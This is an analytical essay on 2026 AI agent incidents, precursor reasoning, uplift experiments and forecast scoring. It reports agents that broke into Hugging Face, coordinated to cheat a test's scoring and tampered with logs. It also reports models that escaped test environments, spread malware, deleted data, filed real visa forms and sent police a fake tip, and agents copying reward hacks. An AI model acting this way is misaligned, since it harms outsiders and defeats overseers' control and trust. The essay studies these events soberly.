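The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. Nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original records have disappeared.

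Heinrich was also writing about accidents of the same kind. If people slip 330 times on the same wet floor, who breaks a hip is a matter of luck, and mopping the floor prevents both the bruises and the broken hip. The ratio does not show how many slips to expect for each explosion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether a tower of fuel will overflow.

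A lower number of reported accidents does not always mean a lower risk of death. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths were more common when companies reported fewer accidents. Among US airlines, Barnett and Wang (2000) found no sign that those with more minor incidents were more dangerous to passengers. This may be partly because careful companies report more of their small accidents, which makes their safety records look worse.

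A near miss is therefore good evidence about a disaster if it involved some of the same events that would lead to the disaster. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did, unlike an injury in the plant's car park. The comparison is harder for AI agents because nobody has seen the disaster, so people have to argue about what events would lead to it.

### What the agents did in 2026

In the most serious case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site, to try to do better on the test. Early accounts described one or two agents. In an independent review, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner,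 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the review (2026), the agents spent days working together on ways to cheat without being caught by the test's scoring, and some tried to tamper with logs.

More incidents came to light over the following weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left traces on other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, which they edited about 30 times between May and July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

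Anthropic described four incidents of its own, in which models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but mistakes in setting up the exercises had given them access. In the incident that worried the company most, 15 outside machines installed malware that the model had published, and the model then got into a security firm's database. In another, a model copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

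The company's October disclosures were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", although some involved government websites. One agent was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one, sending the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one was sent in May and 19 in August.

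Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as a possible witness. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the delay. A false lead can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, so the outcome could have been worse than it apparently was.

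### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common vocabulary for such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

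A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Both differ from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, which may not involve hacking. For example, an agent could cause a control incident by making payments without permission.

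| Event | Known effect on outsiders | Status under the federal definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Agents broke into the company's systems | Control incident |
| Visa applications | Officials received 20 useless forms | Probably a control incident |
| False murder tip | Police received a false lead | Probably a control incident |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a safeguard stops it | None | Near-miss, unless the attempt itself compromised a control |
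| An agent follows malicious instructions that an attacker hid on a web page | Varies | Not a control incident in itself, because the attacker directed the action |

These definitions do not require harm, so the visa applications probably count as a control incident, even though they were a near miss in the usual sense. Reading a federal count of control incidents as a count of injuries or losses will therefore overstate the damage. But a definition based only on harm would leave out most of the cases that show how safeguards fail. Hoefer argues that collecting close calls can show which failures keep recurring and which alarming behaviour rarely leads to harm.

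### Tens of thousands of events

The largest figure comes from the news site Axios, where Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. Some events occurred in tests designed to make models misbehave, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, fairly asks about the rest. The absence of known harm is also weak reassurance, because Anthropic took two months to notice a false police tip.

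Models can produce a total this large without misbehaving often. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could complete only by leaving. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts, although most tests give a model less reason to try.

The NRC's method would turn such a total into an estimate of risk, but it requires the chance that each event would have ended in disaster. For nuclear plants, that chance comes from detailed models of pumps, valves and backup power. Nobody has a comparable model of AI agents. The absence of a catastrophe so far puts only a loose upper limit on the chance. If there were 30,000 independent events and none led to catastrophe, the rule of three puts their average chance of doing so below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At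 that limit, 60,000 similar events the following year would lead to six catastrophes on average.

The events are not independent either. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were working together, so their attack is closer to one failure than to 700. An average over all 30,000 would also combine the Hugging Face breach with thousands of trivial attempts that could not realistically have done damage.

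Anthropic's search for incidents shows how misleading a simple rate can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking exercises in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. When it later rebuilt one of the situations as a simulation, the model responsible, Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures are compatible because in few of the original runs did breaking into a real system look like the way to finish the task. Such situations could become much more common if companies gave agents more freedom on the internet, and incidents could then increase sharply even if the models stayed the same.

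### The case that worse is coming

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people overseeing them. He told Scientific American that people should take the incidents extremely seriously. Agents from several developers repeatedly took useful routes their operators had not authorised, and Hobbhahn points out that the companies have not managed to stop this despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

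There is good evidence that the behaviour is widespread. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) adds Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to the list of developers whose agents got out of their test environments. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR started before the July breach, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents went beyond their task and also deceived someone or concealed what they had done. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that they regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off. Its severity may prove to be exceptional, but agents have behaved similarly in other cases.

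It is less clear that these events are steps toward a catastrophe. The loss of control that people fear most involves an AI system that pursues its own aims, hides them and resists shutdown. An agent that files a real form instead of a practice one shows little of this behavior. A thousand more such errors would be little evidence that a catastrophe is likely, just as more sprained ankles at the refinery would be little evidence that an explosion is likely. The Hugging Face breach is closer to the feared case, because the agents cooperated for days against their operator's wishes and some tried to tamper with records. But they were trying to succeed on a test that OpenAI had given them. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

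That is only partly reassuring, since a catastrophe might not require an AI system with aims of its own. One of the faults Anthropic identified was recklessness, meaning that a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. A reckless agent with control of a power grid could do enormous damage while carrying out an ordinary task. The 2026 incidents are true precursors to that kind of disaster, and they fell short of it mainly because the agents didn't have access to something more dangerous.

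This interpretation would gain support if serious incidents continued in ordinary use, where agents have their normal safeguards and nobody has asked them to hack anything, or if newer models concealed more of what they did. Anthropic's results so far are mildly encouraging. In the simulation, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the company is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

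### The case for an ordinary security failure

Security specialists told Axios in August that agents had been leaving their test environments for years. They were surprised that large AI companies had no controls that would have shown the companies this as it happened. In Scientific American, the AI researcher Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the decisions people made.

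Anthropic's incidents fit this account well. The company had switched off the safeguards used in its public models, as is standard in such tests. It believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Its new monitoring system, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in later tests.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures and said that its models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September, after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed the evidence it was given. Making it clearer that the targets were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's other models did better.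 One broke off its attack when it identified the systems as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Another became much less likely to attack when there were signs that it had no authorisation.

Faulty security was therefore necessary but not sufficient. An ordinary program connected to the internet by mistake does not try to break into a company. When Anthropic's simulation changed only the model and kept the situation the same, the rate of harmful action fell by more than half, so the model's own tendencies clearly matter too.

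The security explanation would look stronger if serious incidents became rare once companies isolated their tests properly, even as models grew more capable, and weaker if agents kept getting through barriers that independent experts had judged sound. Deciding this requires good records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends looking at the tools an agent used and at its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But the chain of thought can mislead. Anthropic now says its claims in July about what its models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models wrote.

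### The case that companies inflated the story

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that journalists and politicians adopted a story that flatters the AI industry. At a security conference in August, an OpenAI manager called the breach a "watershed moment for computer security". Commentators then described the agents as a society or a set of civilisations, and a member of Congress said they had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents". Higgins says that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they did more or less what their training led them to do.

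The criticism of the language is mostly fair, and the public evidence does have gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. Higgins points out that the report did not address how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the agents had penetrated Hugging Face. The companies also stand to gain from appearing to have built powerful systems. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, the same month as its latest disclosures.

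However, the sequence of disclosures does not look much like exaggeration for profit. The early accounts understated the breach, and an outside review raised the number of attackers from one or two to about 700. The companies also took expensive steps. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly paused some of its training too. Higgins says the agents coordinated as OpenAI had instructed, but METR describes their message board as unsanctioned. The agents' full instructions and permissions would settle this factual disagreement.

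The case that the breach was exaggerated would be much stronger if those documents showed that OpenAI had told the agents to communicate and had allowed them to contact outside systems. A detailed account showing that the losses at Hugging Face were trivial would also strengthen it. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It will have at least eight weeks and much wider access, including to employees who may share confidential information, so its findings should be a better test of whether a company's own account can be trusted. For now, Higgins makes a good argument against the way people talked about the breach but has only a weak case against the claim that it was serious.

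### Whether loss of control is still hypothetical

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company took significant actions against their operators' wishes, and the operators did not notice in time to prevent them. Outsiders were harmed as a result. If this counts as loss of control, sceptics can no longer dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical. They had some grounds for doing so before 2026, since very few cases in the AI Incident Database involved AI systems pursuing their own goals.

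People who warn of extinction usually mean a worse failure, in which humans try to stop an AI system and cannot. That did not happen in any of the 2026 cases. The companies ended the incidents they found, paused their training runs and changed their tests. The 2023 ITIF essay understated the risk of smaller failures, but these cases do not refute its prediction that humans would stay in control.

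How far the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person had predicted. Suppose the chance that agents would break into an outside company without instructions by the end of 2026 was 80% on one view and 5% on another. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now put about 94% on the first. But many people expected agents to misbehave like this and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely, and the breach is no evidence against their position. The incidents are more troubling as evidence about detection. OpenAI's agents were editing the chemistry wiki two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and police had the false murder tip for more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew that its model had written it.

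## Experiments that test a danger before it causes harm

Anthropic understood its agent incidents better after it rebuilt one as a simulation and changed the details one at a time. Researchers can also run experiments on a danger that has not yet caused an incident. They cannot ask people to start an epidemic or rig an election, so they test one step toward the harm in a setting where nobody gets hurt. How much they learn about the whole danger depends on the steps they left out.

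### From capability to harm

Misuse of an AI system harms people only after a series of steps. The system must have a *capability*, such as answering hard questions about viruses. It must also give someone *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the system than with existing tools. Someone must then attempt an attack, and the attack must succeed and cause damage.

Standard sets of test questions, called *benchmarks*, measure capability. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't. The group without AI should have the internet, because a real attacker would. The comparison then gives evidence about *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that from existing technology.

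If AI makes untrained people more likely to succeed at some kind of attack and nothing else changes, the total risk rises by a smaller factor, because those people account for only part of it. If their share of the risk is *s* and AI multiplies their chance of success by *u*, the total grows by a factor of 1 + *s*(*u* − 1). A fivefold uplift for people who account for 10% of the risk therefore raises the total by 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift among laboratory novices to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The formula gives a doubling if novices account for a quarter of the risk, though the forecasters may also have expected AI to lead more people to try.

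### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work. The research nonprofit Active Site tested this in a trial from June to August 2025, of which Righetti was a senior author. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only 8 and 10 participants.

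Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the "core" tasks, together modelled part of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

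| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task 1 | 69% | 55% |
| Core task 2 | 16% | 18% |
| Core task 3 | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Follow-on task | 10% | 7% |

On the main outcome, four people succeeded with AI and five succeeded without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes would have given the AI group the higher rate.

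The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13% and rules out 40%. AI could still have doubled the success rate, because a doubling lies inside the confidence interval for the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore does not show that AI gave novices no help.

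The other outcomes suggest a little help. In the full groups, no difference on a single task was statistically significant, although core task 1 came close, with a lead that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users completed that task, compared with 63% of the others. This difference was significant but is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for it. AI users also finished core task 1 about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four tasks after the warm-up.

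Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help looks more likely than none, and a large effect looks unlikely for these people and models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reports "some confidence there was not a large effect".

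### Novices at a computer

A second study found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with AI or with the internet alone.

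AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, but the comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so many participants were not using the AI as effectively as they could have.

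On one benchmark, AI users scored 53% and participants without AI scored 58%. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which may have left the AI little to add. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is weaker evidence than the rest.

The gap between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance, since their confidence intervals do not quite overlap. One possible explanation is that a model can supply the whole answer to a task done at a computer, while laboratory work also requires participants to handle materials properly and judge by eye whether something has worked. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Help with the early steps also makes little difference to the final result if most people fail at a later one. On core task 2, the AI users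 were ahead at every step except the last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

That is only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice on a part of core task 2 that needs no manual skill. The original paper had counted 56 AI users as completing this part, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group. The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

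According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. Active Site plans to repeat its study, and Righetti proposes running such trials every six months, but the reanalysis is the closest thing to an update so far. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

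### Political persuasion

Experiments on persuasion can be far larger, because they need only a website and paid volunteers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

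In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moves it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

These tests gave little support to some common fears. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model would add only about 1.6. But a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o after the researchers added a system that picked its most persuasive replies. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but also made some models less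 accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

A nine-point effect in a survey may not carry over to an election. The experiment measured how far a conversation moved people who were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI system. If 1% of voters had one such conversation a month before polling day, and 40% of the effect lasted, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.04 points. If a third of voters had one, it would move by about 1.2 points. These points measure agreement on a single issue, which may not change anyone's vote, and rival campaigns would use the same tools to push the other way.

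AI's mild effect on the 2024 elections doesn't show how dangerous AI persuasion in conversation is either, because those elections mainly tested fake images and recordings. AI has since become more persuasive in conversation, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports. We still don't know how many people will have these conversations outside a study.

### Cheating among AI agents

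Some hazards need no human attacker, such as *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each experiment's design in advance.

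When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These cheats arose spontaneously, so an unusually tempting problem could have caused both the first cheat and the later ones. To rule this out, Vaid also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another.

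In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

The experiments also tested precautions. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was already labelled as accepted. An incident report could hardly have separated these effects, because many things differ at once in a real incident. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

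It is less certain how far the results apply elsewhere. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Agents that cheated on one problem often cheated on the next, though this largely stopped when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

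Nobody was hurt, and cheating on a practice problem is far from a disaster. Real harm would require a company to run teams of agents with a faulty check, on work where bad results matter. The breach of Hugging Face, where agents had spent days cooperating to cheat on a test, makes this scenario believable. It does not show how often a first cheat appears in agents doing ordinary work, which Vaid leaves for future research.

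### What the experiments leave out

The biology studies tested beginners, but a trained scientist with one gap in their knowledge may gain more from AI and has less left to learn. Righetti notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is new research. A trial also measures how typical people perform, but an attack needs only one exceptional person. If 1 person in 100 could do something dangerous with AI's help, there would be a 46% chance that a random group of 77 included no such person.

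Results also go out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A finding of little uplift may hold only for the models tested, but if novices gained a lot from the models of 2025, they could presumably gain at least as much from better ones. People may also learn to use the models better. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

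Even eight weeks is short compared with how long people use these systems. A nine-minute conversation about politics is weak evidence of what years of daily advice from a politically slanted chatbot would do, and the most serious reports about mental health involve months of use.

Finally, a test may be easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but it also barred participants from asking anyone for help and from studying outside the sessions. Righetti says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Another problem is that AI agents may detect that they are being tested, as newer models did in Anthropic's simulation.

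## Forecasts of AI progress and harm, scored against results

Active Site's laboratory trial surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before the results came out, 77 of them had written down how many novices they expected to succeed, so anyone can now check how far each prediction was too high or too low. Most warnings about AI include no number or date to check, and nearly all the forecasts scored so far concern AI's progress rather than harm.

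### Eighteen months of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. *Superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

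Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Some of them come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and the public. The table gives the main results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
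| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
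| Large effects on economic output and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Just that summer, top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Some of those forecasters were AI systems, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about politics and current affairs, so general forecasting skill evidently did not help much here.

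Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one since 2024. He also treated test scores as if they rose by a steady number of points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did. If AI passes a level in July that was forecast for December, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's prediction that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. This bias can't explain a score of 94% where he expected 32%, but it may exaggerate how one-sided the whole record is.

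Forecasts over a single year were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system scored 72.6%. They were badly wrong only on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. A small error about the speed of progress matters little over one year but grows each year, which may be why the longer forecasts failed.

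All these results are about progress, revenue and use. They show that people who dismissed AI as overhyped were mostly wrong about its abilities, but not that anyone underestimated the harm.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months at 65% of the scenario's speed and 16 months at 75%.

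Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging; without that step, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They chose the lower figure, which counts in their favour because they were assessing their own predictions.

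Even at 65%, the scenario was closer to the truth than most of the forecasts that Todd reviewed. But only its least alarming predictions can be checked so far. Correct guesses about revenue and test scores in 2025 are weak evidence about whether AI companies will later lose control of their systems, and it is too early to check that part of the scenario.

### Experts on the risk of an epidemic

Some forecasts cover harm as well as capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that, by early 2026,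 AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. An error in forecasting capability can directly cause an error in estimating harm. If someone puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test, then to be consistent they can put the chance of AI passing at no more than 20%. Once AI passes, their estimate of the chance of an epidemic should rise fivefold, to 1.5%.

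The experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

There is some reason to doubt the fivefold increase. After o3 had met the condition, the institute asked the 77 forecasters of the laboratory trial for the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because this was a different panel and its definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But many conditional forecasts can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of something else that affects the outcome. Alexander explains that "if the Democrats win,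 will the economy be bad?" is a poor guide to whether Democrats harm the economy, because a bad economy may be the reason they won. Similarly, an expert asked to imagine AI passing the test by early 2026 may have imagined much faster progress in general, so the 1.5% may include dangers that have little to do with the test.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI. The table's last column divides one median by the other to show roughly how much each group expected AI to help.

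| Group | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| *Result of the trial* | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the groups were small. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the simulated samples used to check it.

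The virologists mainly overestimated beginners. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, over four times the real figure, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for newcomers. They also expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference.

The trial does not strongly contradict any of the forecasts of AI's effect, because the ratio that Hong and colleagues measured could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes all three ratios in the table. The trial is stronger evidence against the forecast success rates. It suggests that no more than about 13% of such novices would succeed with AI, whereas the median forecast was 27%. Forecasters clearly underestimated the difficulty of the work and probably overestimated how much AI would help.

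Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. That shift seems about right for a small trial with an unclear result. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both figures could easily be too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the novices of 2025.

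### Whether forecasters underestimate ability and overestimate effects

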